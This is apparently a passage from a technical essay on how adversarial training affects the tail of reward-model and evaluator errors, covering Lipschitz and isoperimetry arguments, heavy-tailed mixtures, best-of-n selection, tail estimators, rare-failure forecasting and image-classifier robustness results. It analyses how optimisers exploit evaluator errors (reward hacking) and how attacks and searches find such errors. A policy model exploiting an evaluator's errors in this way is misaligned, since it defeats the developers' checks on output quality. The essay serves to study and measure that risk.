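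The inner maximum is also only an estimate. Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves back into S whenever a step leaves it. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They note that this doesn't rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss, though such maxima seem hard to find by following gradients. If none of an image's 100,000 starts reaches such a maximum, the probability that a random start would reach one could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

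Text has no obvious equivalent of the small changes that adversarial training allows to images. For Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier, S was roughly the set of all short texts. Solving the min-max problem over that set would bound every error that matters, but nobody can search all of it.

### From smoothness to a light tail

Another argument avoids listing attacks and relies on smoothness. A function f is *L-Lipschitz* if its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study inputs on which every such function stays close to its average. Their condition, *isoperimetry* with constant c in d dimensions, is that for every bounded L-Lipschitz function f and every t ≥ 0,

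P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−d·t² / (2c·L²)).

A quantity with this property is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning its tail falls at least as fast as that of some normal distribution. Here, that distribution has standard deviation L·√(c/d).

If the evaluator's error is L-Lipschitz and the base policy's outputs satisfy isoperimetry, then by the definition of isoperimetry the error has a sub-Gaussian tail whose scale is proportional to L. For example, with isoperimetry constant c = 1, dimension d = 100 and L = 5, the scale is 0.5, and the probability that the error differs from its mean by 2 or more is at most 7 in 10,000. If training halves L, this bound falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

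This argument supports a change in the tail's scale rather than its class. The bound holds for any finite L, so under these premises the tail was already light before adversarial training. Training would change the class only if the error was not Lipschitz in any useful sense beforehand and became so afterward.

Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional normal distributions, for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and for mild distortions of these. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, also considers inputs that satisfy a weaker condition, in which the exponent contains t instead of t². Lipschitz functions of such inputs have only an exponential tail in general. With exponential errors, best-of-n reaches a plateau, and lowering L would raise that plateau without removing it. In the earlier example with Laplace errors, halving the scale raises the share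 of right answers at the plateau from 73 to 88 per cent, and halving the scale again raises the share to 98 per cent.

Without an assumption about how the inputs are distributed, smoothness no longer improves the bound. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that a standard inequality still gives a bound for functions with values between −1 and 1, but that bound does not depend on L.

### Do the premises hold for text?

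The argument needs a distance between texts, but not coordinates. Peter notes that the condition makes sense in any space with a distance and a probability distribution. One could use *edit distance*, the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Bubeck and Sellke say that for less common distances, the main difficulty seems to be finding realistic cases that satisfy isoperimetry.

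A bias towards length shows what can go wrong. Imagine an evaluator that over-scores every text by 0.01 per token. Under edit distance its error is Lipschitz with L = 0.01, which is very smooth. But the error is proportional to length, so if the lengths of the base policy's outputs followed a power law, the error would too. Lowering L to 0.001 would make every error ten times smaller and leave the class as it was. (A limit on length would cut the tail off.)

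A language model's outputs also fall into clusters, such as poems, programs and medical advice. Even if each cluster satisfies isoperimetry, the condition only keeps a cluster's errors close to that cluster's own average. If the evaluator badly over-scores one rare cluster, such as answers in a language it handles poorly, that cluster can supply nearly all the large errors. Bubeck and Sellke, and separately Peter, prove results for mixtures of this kind, but about how smoothly a model can fit its data, not about the tail of the pooled errors.

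Most evaluators of text are transformers, networks built around *self-attention*, an operation in which each token draws on information from other tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form of this operation is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded. However, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) observes that a model has finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded. Some finite L therefore always exists, but it may be far too large to be useful.

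Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep L small by constraining the weights of transformers. A model with 145 million parameters and a guaranteed L below 10 reached 21.2 per cent accuracy on internet text, against 39.4 per cent for an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary model required letting the guaranteed bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, and a tail bound with a scale proportional to that number rules nothing out. The guaranteed bound is very pessimistic, though, because it is calculated by assuming the worst case in every component of the network at once. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, against 148,480 in the ordinary one. The study used language models rather than evaluators, and did not train them on attacks.

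A model's behavior on ordinary text may be more relevant than its worst case, but an attacker isn't limited to ordinary text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the local Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows at most like the square root of the text's length, for tokens of limited size. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, it grew only like the fourth root. On adversarial inputs, it grew like the square root. At these rates, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the constant by about 3 on real text and by 10 on adversarial inputs. If evaluators behave the same way, which is an inference, a developer who measures smoothness on the base policy's outputs will underestimate what a search can exploit.

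Smoothing the evaluator's score can also create errors. The argument requires the *error*, which is the score minus the true value, to be smooth, but the true value can jump. In the rubric for chest pain, recommending an unsafe dose lowers the true value by 0.6, and changing a single word can make a dose unsafe. Suppose the evaluator is so smooth that one changed word moves its score by at most 0.1. The errors on the safe and unsafe versions then differ by at least 0.5, so the score for at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. In general, if two texts at distance r differ in true value by D, an L-Lipschitz evaluator's score is off by at least (D − L·r)/2 on one of them. Making an evaluator less sensitive to irrelevant changes can therefore make it miss relevant ones.

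Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this in image classifiers. They made small edits to images that changed the class human labellers assigned, but classifiers trained or certified to withstand small changes still output the original class. Defences against the usual attacks reduced accuracy on these images. In this clear case of relocation, errors moved from changes that should not affect the classification to changes that should. This result doesn't show that errors always move. No theorem establishes that fixing one error must create another, and the lower bound above applies only where true value changes faster than the score can.

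Fitting the training data can limit how smooth an evaluator is. Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem shows that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its L must be at least of the order of √(nd/p), under isoperimetry and some technical conditions. For a fixed model size, quadrupling the number of labels doubles this minimum. Each round of adversarial training adds labels, so it could raise L unless the developers also enlarge the model or stop training before it fits the noise. This last step is an inference, because the theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution, and attacks chosen against the current model don't meet that assumption.

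### When a few heavy-tailed errors remain

The main argument against a change of class doesn't need a distance between texts. Suppose a share ε of the errors comes from a heavy-tailed source and the rest from a light-tailed one. The tail function is then

P(X > x) = (1 − ε) · P(light error > x) + ε · P(heavy error > x).

The second term multiplied by e^(tx) grows without bound however small ε is, so training that shrinks ε without making it zero leaves the tail heavy. Gui and colleagues proved that, for independent errors and bounded true value, the average true value of best-of-n's selections then returns to the base policy's average as n grows.

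A smaller ε means this happens at a larger n. Among n outputs, the chance that at least one has an error from the heavy-tailed source is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Gui and colleagues show that the heavy-tailed source can change the winner's average true value by at most this chance times the range of true values. With ε = 10⁻³, the chance is 6 per cent at n = 64 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it is 0.06 per cent at n = 64, 1 per cent at n = 1,000 and 63 per cent at n = 100,000.

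The onset is thus at roughly n = 1/ε, so cutting ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ moves it from about 1,000 samples to about 100,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 5.9 nats at the first onset and 10.5 at the second, so a hundredfold reduction in frequency delays the onset by only 4.6 nats.

A search of about 1/ε draws is likely to include a heavy-tailed error, but that error must still outscore everything else. In the table's mixture of normal and power-law errors, when ε = 10⁻³, the two sources supply equally many errors above 3.8, and an error that large occurs about once in 7,000 draws. When ε = 10⁻⁵, the equivalent threshold is 4.9, and an error that large occurs about once in 1.2 million draws. The onset comes later than 1/ε in both cases, but training still delays it by a factor of the same order as the reduction in ε.

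Whether postponement is enough depends on the optimiser. At ε = 10⁻⁵, a developer who draws 64 outputs and picks one would almost never meet a heavy-tailed error. A reinforcement learning run that samples a million outputs would meet about ten, and it can make whatever earns a high reward more common. A limit on KL divergence helps little. The policy that Kwa and colleagues construct boosts the outputs above a threshold t. Making large errors rarer makes such a policy harder to find, but barely increases the KL divergence it needs. With a tail of x^(−3), making every large error 100,000 times rarer raises the KL divergence needed for a gain of 10 only from 0.15 to 0.27 nats at t = 1,000, and from 0.002 to 0.004 at t = 100,000.

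A developer also cannot confirm by sampling that the heavy-tailed source is gone. Gui and colleagues prove that for any tested number of samples and any tolerance, there is another possible evaluator whose best-of-n curve stays within that tolerance of the observed curve over the whole tested range but later returns to the base policy's average. A curve that rises up to n = 512 therefore does not guarantee a gain at n = 100,000. Adversarial training has the same limitation when it stops because attackers no longer find errors, since this shows only that the remaining errors are rare under their search method.

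The method of search also determines which errors training removes. Suppose an evaluator has several separate defects. The first affects one output in 10 and causes errors of 2, the next affects one in 100 and causes errors of 4, and so on, with each defect ten times rarer and its errors twice as large. Together they make a tail close to a power law. Attackers who sample outputs from the base policy will find the common defects first. If training fixes the first three, errors become a thousand times rarer overall, but errors of 16 or more are exactly as frequent as before. Attackers who look for the highest scores might instead find the rare defects with the largest errors first.

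The mixture argument assumes, however, that some heavy-tailed errors survive training. If they all have one cause, such as the judge's tendency to overrate answers with a particular closing line, and training removes that cause completely, then ε is zero and the tail's class changes. So the argument doesn't rule out that adversarial training can make a heavy tail light, but it does prove that this requires removing the heavy-tailed errors completely, and that no finite sample can confirm their complete removal.

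Some evaluators may have no heavy tail to remove. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so the researchers had to construct heavy-tailed rewards for their experiments. For such models, it is more practical to ask how adversarial training changes weight, scale and location.

### How much a smaller scale can do

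Scale can matter greatly even when every error is normal. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean 0. Suppose also that adversarial training teaches the evaluator to stop over-scoring the most flattering wrong answers, which lowers the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores from 1.5 to 1.2. The tail class stays the same, but by the formula of Yano and colleagues, the turn moves from about 7 samples to about 270,000, or from about 1.1 to 11.5 nats of KL divergence.

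These numbers are rough because the formula keeps only the leading term. A direct calculation finds the score that right and wrong answers exceed equally often. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that score is 3, and one in 44 answers of each kind exceeds it. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the score is 6, and only one in 3.5 million does. Both turning points come later than under the formula, and the improvement is even larger.

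The difference in spread between right and wrong answers matters more than the overall spread. If training shrank all scores by a fifth, the standard deviations would fall to 0.8 and 1.2 and the gap between the means to 0.8, so the turn would stay at 7. If the gap stayed at 1 while both standard deviations fell by a fifth, the turn would move only to about 23. If training brought the standard deviation of wrong answers below that of right ones, there would be no turn, and accuracy would approach 100 per cent as n grows. A training method that mainly removes over-scoring of wrong answers may therefore achieve far more than one that makes the evaluator more cautious about everything, which may achieve very little.

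Reducing the scale of the errors has a milder effect when they are normal and independent of true value. If true value has variance 1 and the errors have variance 4, the winner's average true value is 0.45 times the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the mean. Halving the errors raises this factor to 0.71. The winner's average true value rises with n in both cases, so training changes only how fast it rises.

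### Clipped and squashed scores

A developer who wanted only a light tail could get one much more easily than by adversarial training. They could *clip* the scores, replacing every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, or *squash* them with a smooth increasing function that levels off, such as the logistic function. Both methods bound the scores above, so if true value is bounded too, the errors have a light right-hand tail.

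Best-of-n picks an output using only the ranking of the scores, so squashing the scores with a strictly increasing function can change the tail class of an evaluator's errors without changing which output it picks.

Measures of the tail near a maximum score have the same weakness. *Best-of-Tails* describes how many scores lie near the top of a 0-to-1 scale with P(1 − U ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ), where U is the score. At κ = 1, 1 per cent of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum, and at κ = 4, 32 per cent do. Squaring each output's distance from the maximum doubles κ without changing the ranking. A selection rule that adapts to κ would then behave differently, although the scores contain the same information about quality.

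Clipping does affect best-of-n, because it creates ties. If scores are clipped at the 99th percentile and ties are broken at random, then for large n the winner is a random output from the top 1 per cent. Suppose the dangerous errors make up the top 0.01 per cent of scores. A large enough search picks one of them almost every time without clipping, but only once in 100 times with it, which is about the same rate as best-of-100 without clipping. Clipping at the 99th percentile therefore has much the same effect as limiting n to 100, and it also loses any real improvement above that percentile.

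In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the scores matters as well as their order, so squashing them has an effect. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so errors that the base policy makes once in a million outputs can rise to at most 2.2 per cent of outputs. At β = 0.05 the factor is nearly 500 million, so the bound no longer limits how common these errors can become.

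The effect of the squash also depends on where the developer applies it. Kwa and colleagues consider squashing the policy's *average* score instead of each output's score. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can then raise its average to where the function levels off while barely increasing its KL divergence. Raising the average further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the KL penalty determines which policies are near-optimal, and all of them have about as much true value as the base policy.

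Kwa and colleagues say such transformations can be acceptable in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.

A ceiling on scores distorts the goal when true value is heavy-tailed. It also undermines the assumption that errors are independent of true value, which the reassuring theorems about light tails rely on. The possible over-scoring grows as answers get worse, from zero for an answer that deserves the maximum score to the full range for a worthless one. Errors are then most harmful among the worst outputs, and a light tail doesn't guarantee that a stronger search will find better outputs.

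## How can the tail of an evaluator's errors be measured?

The tail of an evaluator's errors is hard to measure because large errors are rare, so an ordinary sample contains few of them. An error is also the score minus the true value, so someone has to determine the true value of each output. Researchers have mostly avoided one of these problems, either by studying scores instead of errors or by extrapolating from fairly rare failures to very rare ones.

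### Plots and the Hill estimator

The simplest tool is a *quantile plot*, which plots each value in the sorted sample against the value at the same rank in a reference distribution. If the reference has the right shape, the points lie on a straight line, whatever the sample's mean and scale. With an exponential reference, a lighter tail bends the line down at the right-hand end, and a heavy tail bends it up more and more steeply. Judging the tail this way depends on the last few points, which are the noisiest.

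A *log-survival plot* shows the tail function directly, by plotting the share of the sample above x on a logarithmic scale. Gui and colleagues point out that its slope far to the right determines which of the three regimes of best-of-n applies when errors are independent of true value. They recommend plotting only wrong answers. These are all worth 0, so their scores are their errors.

The *Hill estimator*, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, turns the shape of the tail into a number. Sort the values from largest to smallest as x₁, x₂ and so on, and choose how many of the largest to use, K. Then

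H = (1/K) · [log(x₁/x_(K+1)) + log(x₂/x_(K+1)) + … + log(x_K/x_(K+1))].

If the tail function is a power law x^(−a), a value that exceeds a threshold u also exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−a). The logarithm of the value's ratio to u therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, and H estimates that mean. A larger H indicates a heavier tail.

Suppose the five largest of 100 errors are 10, 7.1, 5.8, 5 and 4.5, which is about what the power law x^(−2) would give. With K = 4, the four logarithms are 0.80, 0.46, 0.25 and 0.11, so H is 0.40 and the estimated exponent is 2.5, compared with a true exponent of 2. For a power law the standard error of H is roughly H/√K, which is 0.2 here, so the estimate could easily have been much further off.

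The estimator also gives a positive number for a light tail, so a single value of H is weak evidence of a heavy tail. Heavy and light tails differ in how H changes with K. In a sample of 10,000 from the power law x^(−2), H stays near 0.5 for K = 1,000, 100 and 10. In an exponential sample of the same size, H falls from about 0.32 to 0.18 to 0.13 over the same values of K. A small K makes the estimate noisy, while a large K includes ordinary values that carry little information about the tail.

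H also depends on where zero is, which is a problem for reward models. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers learn only the differences between scores, so their zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to each of the five errors above changes the estimated exponent from 2.5 to 6.6. With enough data the shift would stop mattering, but few samples are that large.

### Measurements of reward-model scores

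In 2024, Kwa and colleagues applied these methods to two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written, each starting from five random tokens.

Starling's scores on the sequences from Llama looked light-tailed by every method. They were close to normal, the exponential quantile plot curved downward, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize as K changed. The smaller model's scores on random tokens also looked roughly normal.

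The ambiguous case was Starling on random tokens. Its scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier stood apart on the exponential plot. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores, which is consistent with a power law with exponent 5. But an exponential distribution that starts at zero also gives 0.20 when K is about 1.6 per cent of the sample, so the estimate doesn't show whether the tail is exponential or follows a power law. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the sequences from Llama, since nobody would use random tokens as a base policy.

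They also searched for high-scoring strings directly, because sampling explores the extreme tail slowly. The highest-scoring string they found is the improbable one described earlier, and using it 1 per cent of the time requires 13.35 nats. The paper reports a gain of 0.0257 in average score, but its printed formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.0190. The larger figure would be right if ordinary replies averaged −0.3329, so the formula may be missing a minus sign.

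The gain is tiny in either case. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only outputs from the top 1 in 630,000 of the base policy's score distribution, which would raise the average score by more than 4.6 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. The search found no sign of the enormous gains for few nats that make heavy tails dangerous, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

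Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors. They acknowledge that scores can be light-tailed while true value and error are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual. It may be less unusual than they suggest. For example, an evaluator might give ordinary scores to a few catastrophically bad outputs. Its errors on those outputs would be enormous, but the distribution of scores would not reveal them. Errors of this kind don't help an output get the highest score, so they matter less for selection than for whoever receives the output.

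The sample size also limits what these plots can show. A kind of error that never appears among 16,000 outputs could still occur as often as once in about 5,300, at 95 per cent confidence. A heavy-tailed source that supplies one error in 100,000 would probably not appear in these plots.

### Measuring errors where answers can be checked

Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, so the true values were known. Their main data came from PPE, a public benchmark for reward models that has 32 answers to each prompt and draws on four language models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 pairs of task and reward model. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general exam questions, short Python programs and following precise instructions.

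For each pair, they computed the *tail excess*, which is the share of right answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts. If 16 of the 32 answers to a prompt are right but only one of the top four is, the tail excess for that prompt is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. A negative average means the top-scoring answers are right less often than randomly chosen ones. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the tail excess, so compressing the scores can't improve it.

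The tail excess was negative for six of the 65 pairs, all in programming. With the reward model Eurus-7B, best-of-n improved up to n = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Skywork-Llama-8B also did best at n = 2, but its later loss of 4.3 points could be due to chance. The other four did best at n = 1, so any selection made results worse. One of these four had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

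Another of the four was Starling 7B-alpha, whose score distribution had looked normal to Kwa and colleagues. When it scored programs, its tail excess was −0.157, and best-of-32 was 16.5 points less accurate than a random choice. The two results are compatible because they concern different outputs and different quantities. Together they are a good reason not to treat a light-tailed score distribution as evidence that selection is safe.

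Gui and colleagues then tested whether the tail excess predicts when capping n will help on new data. They split each pair's prompts into two halves, used one half to compute the tail excess and choose a cap, and checked on the other half whether the cap raised accuracy. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests in total, and the cap clearly helped in nine. They compared predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where the cap helped above a random case where it didn't (0.5 for random guessing).

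| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy over all answers | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The difference between tail excess and plain rank accuracy could easily be chance. The six evaluators that failed at the top also ranked programs badly overall, with accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54, although in theory an evaluator can fail at the top and still rank answers well overall. Nine positive cases are also too few to show much about rarer failures. The poor result for the spread of scores is more informative, because the spread is the only one of the three predictors that ignores whether answers are right, and scores alone can't show whether the tail consists of good answers or bad ones.

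The results also depended on which model had written the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs from Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on those from Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between sources. The wrong programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. They were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and more often contained documentation, but less often contained examples or tests. These differences don't establish that polish caused the high scores.

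The format of the input can also change the tail. In a separate experiment, the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several formats. Accuracy showed no clear decline up to n = 256 when the input was the question and answer in the usual chat format. When the input was the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points. When a placeholder replaced the question but the chat format stayed the same, there was again no clear decline. So the missing question alone doesn't explain the decline, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

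This audit cannot determine the tail class. The top four of 32 answers cover the top eighth of scores, a range that matters mostly when n is about 8. Gui and colleagues did not try to estimate the slope of the log-survival plot from so few answers per prompt.

### A tail index for each prompt

Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the tail should be measured within each prompt. Pooling errors across prompts can produce a heavy tail even when no single prompt has one. If the errors on each prompt are normal but their variance differs between prompts, the pooled errors have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and for a suitable distribution of variances they follow a Student t distribution exactly.

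*Best-of-Tails* therefore estimates an index for each prompt separately. Its scores U lie between 0 and 1, so it applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − U), which becomes large as U approaches 1. With top scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 and K = 2, the estimate is (log 4 + log 2)/2, or 1.04. A high estimate means that many answers score close to 1.

The estimates varied widely across 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, with 1,024 answers per prompt. *Best-of-Tails* uses them to choose a selection rule for each prompt. The rule is nearly as aggressive as best-of-n where the index is low and more cautious where it is high. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, this adaptive rule matched or beat the fixed rules in the configurations the paper highlights. These results support treating prompts differently, but they aren't evidence about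 the tails of errors, because the index is calculated from scores alone.

The estimates are also rough. *Best-of-Tails* sets K to about √N for N answers, so the standard error is around 18 per cent of the estimate with 1,024 answers and 38 per cent with 50. Rescaling the scores can also change the index without changing any ranking, so the index would be a poor way to compare an evaluator before and after adversarial training.

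### Failures too rare to sample

Plots and tail indices describe only the errors in the sample. Two lines of work try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in it. Both concern the behaviour of language models rather than the errors of evaluators, but their methods could apply to any precisely defined event, such as an error above 5.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token on inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could run the model on only 65,536 inputs, and they checked the estimates against the results of running it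 on about 4.3 billion.

The more accurate methods used *importance sampling*. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution p, one draws them from another distribution q that makes the failure much more common, and then corrects for the change:

P(failure) = average over draws from q of [p(input)/q(input) if the model fails, otherwise 0].

Suppose a failure has probability 10⁻⁸ under p and 10⁻² under q, and q raises the probability of every failing input by the same factor. On average, 65,536 draws from p would include 0.0007 failures, and the same number from q would include 655, each counted as a millionth of a failure. The estimate is right on average only if q can produce every kind of failing input. If q practically never produces some kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

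Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can provide q, as long as one can calculate how probable its inputs are under p and q. With these probabilities, an attack helps estimate the weight of the tail as well as showing that a failure exists.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The better one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n real samples yield n² artificial ones. This beat naive sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling. The other method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

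Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate could in principle make failures rarer even when no search can find a failing input. Training to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because that estimate comes from inputs on which the model fails. Extrapolation uses the model's activations and needs no failing input. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

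This approach is not yet an established method, since the experiments covered only single tokens, small models and inputs whose tokens were independent of each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same range of probabilities, adds that uncorrelated parts need not be independent unless the activations are jointly normal. If the activations aren't jointly normal, the extrapolation can be biased. This is a problem for measuring tails, where departures from normality are often what is being studied.

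In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model's response to each query in a set shows some undesired behaviour, then extrapolate to a much larger set of queries. The method suits safety classifiers and other yes/no evaluators, whose errors don't vary in size.

The method converts each p to −log(−log p), takes the ten highest values, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each value, and extends that line to make the forecast. Suppose the line shows that 1 query in 100 has p above 0.0001 and 1 in 1,000 has p above 0.01. Between those two points −log p halves, from 9.2 to 4.6, and because the line is straight, it halves again with every further factor of 10. The forecast is therefore that 1 query in 10,000 has p above 0.1 and 1 in 100,000 has p above 0.32.

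For attempts to obtain harmful information, the forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. They missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, but 72 per cent were within one order of magnitude. A curve that fits ordinary queries well can apparently be very wrong about the extreme ones. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the method based on the top ten. The gap was wider for forecasts of how often p exceeds a fixed threshold. The average error there was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the top-ten method and 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal one.

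This method assumes a tail shape and cannot test that assumption. Yano and colleagues explain that the largest of many draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three kinds of distribution: Gumbel (for example, when the draws are normal), Fréchet (for power laws) and Weibull (for some distributions with a ceiling). Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case for their transformed probabilities. Even if they are right, the tail could be heavy or light, because the Gumbel case includes both the normal distribution, which is light-tailed, and the log-normal, which is heavy-tailed by the usual definition.

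They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when attackers adapt, which is the situation adversarial training is meant for. Jones and colleagues note that searching for failures, by contrast, can find failures too rare to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

### What the usual robustness figures reveal

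Studies of adversarial training rarely report any of these quantities. They report how often attacks succeed, how much effort a first success takes, or how long a policy can train before true value falls, and each of these figures gives some information about the tail.

The *attack success rate* measures tail weight at one threshold, for the outputs that the attack produces. Suppose the errors had a power-law tail x^(−2), and retraining cuts the share of attacks that cause an error above 5 from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Large errors may have become ten times rarer, every error may have shrunk by a factor of 3.2, or the tail may have changed class, for example to an exponential. Measuring at a second threshold helps to detect a change of class. If the tail is still that power law, 0.25 per cent of attacks should cause an error above 10, but if it is now exponential, only 0.01 per cent should.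 Telling these two apart requires a few thousand attacks and a record of the size of each error.

*Cost to first failure* gives much the same information. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The full curve of successes against attempts gives more information, especially for a yes/no classifier that gives random verdicts. Suppose 1 per cent of harmful texts get through on the first attempt. If every text has a 1 per cent chance on each attempt, an attacker who submits each text 100 times will get 63 per cent of them through. If the classifier instead always lets through the same 1 per cent of texts and blocks the rest, the attacker will still get only 1 per cent through.

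The number of optimisation steps before reward hacking begins depends on other factors as well as the tail. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors followed a Student t distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom, which has a very heavy tail. As the correlation between score and true value rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the best n rose from 12 to 32 and the later loss shrank by two fifths, but the tail class stayed the same. A later onset after adversarial training is therefore good for the developer, but it doesn't show that the tail has become light. Training steps are also hard to compare between runs with different settings, so n or KL divergence is a better unit.

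| Measurement | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at one threshold | Weight, for outputs the attack produces | Scale, class and other attacks |
| Attack success rate at several thresholds | Weight, and class over the range tested | Larger errors and other attacks |
| Cost to first failure | Weight under the attacker's search | Size of errors, class |
| Amount of optimisation before true value falls | Onset for one optimiser | Whether weight, scale, class or dependence on true value set it |
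| Log-survival plot or Hill estimate of errors | Class and heaviness over the sampled range | Errors too rare for the sample |
| Tail excess | Whether top-scoring outputs are worse than average | Class, and larger searches |
| Importance sampling | Weight far beyond an ordinary sample | Failures the search doesn't reach |
| Forecast from the highest values | Weight beyond the sample, if the assumed shape holds | Class, and new kinds of input |

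None of the studies described here measured a tail index before and after adversarial training. The nearest equivalent is research that tracked image classifiers' probability of failure during robust training. That probability measures the tail's weight rather than its index.

The large sample required may be one reason. In the earlier mixture of normal and power-law errors, the power law dominates only for errors above 3.8, which occur about once in 7,000 outputs. A Hill estimate with a standard error of about 10 per cent needs 100 such errors, and collecting them takes about 700,000 outputs whose true values are known. If adversarial training makes the power-law errors 100 times rarer, the same measurement takes about 120 million outputs. Importance sampling could greatly reduce these numbers, but only for errors that the search can find. If developers trained the evaluator on the results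 of a similar search, the training is most likely to have removed those same errors.

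## What did adversarial training do to the errors of image classifiers and Go programs?

A photograph has a known label and a game of Go has a winner, so researchers can attack a system, retrain it and attack it again without paying anyone to grade the outputs. Their experiments provide good evidence about the weight and location of large errors, some evidence about their scale, and hardly any about tail class.

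### Attacks on images within the threat model

Mądry and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10, letting the attacker change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They altered each batch of training pictures in seven steps that raised the network's loss, then trained the network on the altered pictures. With ordinary training, the same kind of network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack. Results were better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent, while the adversarially trained network was still 89.3 per cent accurate under 100-step attacks from 20 starting points.

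The public leaderboard RobustBench now tests such networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For the same limit of 8 on CIFAR-10, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69 per cent accuracy under attack for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues and calls it the state of the art. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that group's network fifth and one by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the record is somewhat higher. The record is probably at least two years old, because the 98 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from this leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024. Attacks now succeed on less than 30 per cent of pictures, down from 54 per cent, though the older figure comes from a different attack.

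These percentages measure tail weight at one threshold, for one threat model. Mądry and colleagues also give some evidence about the scale of the errors. For a few pictures, the highest losses that attacks could reach were much smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. These losses clustered tightly in both networks, so there was no visible heavy tail for training to remove. However, each cluster came from many attacks on a single picture, and the losses could still vary much more between pictures.

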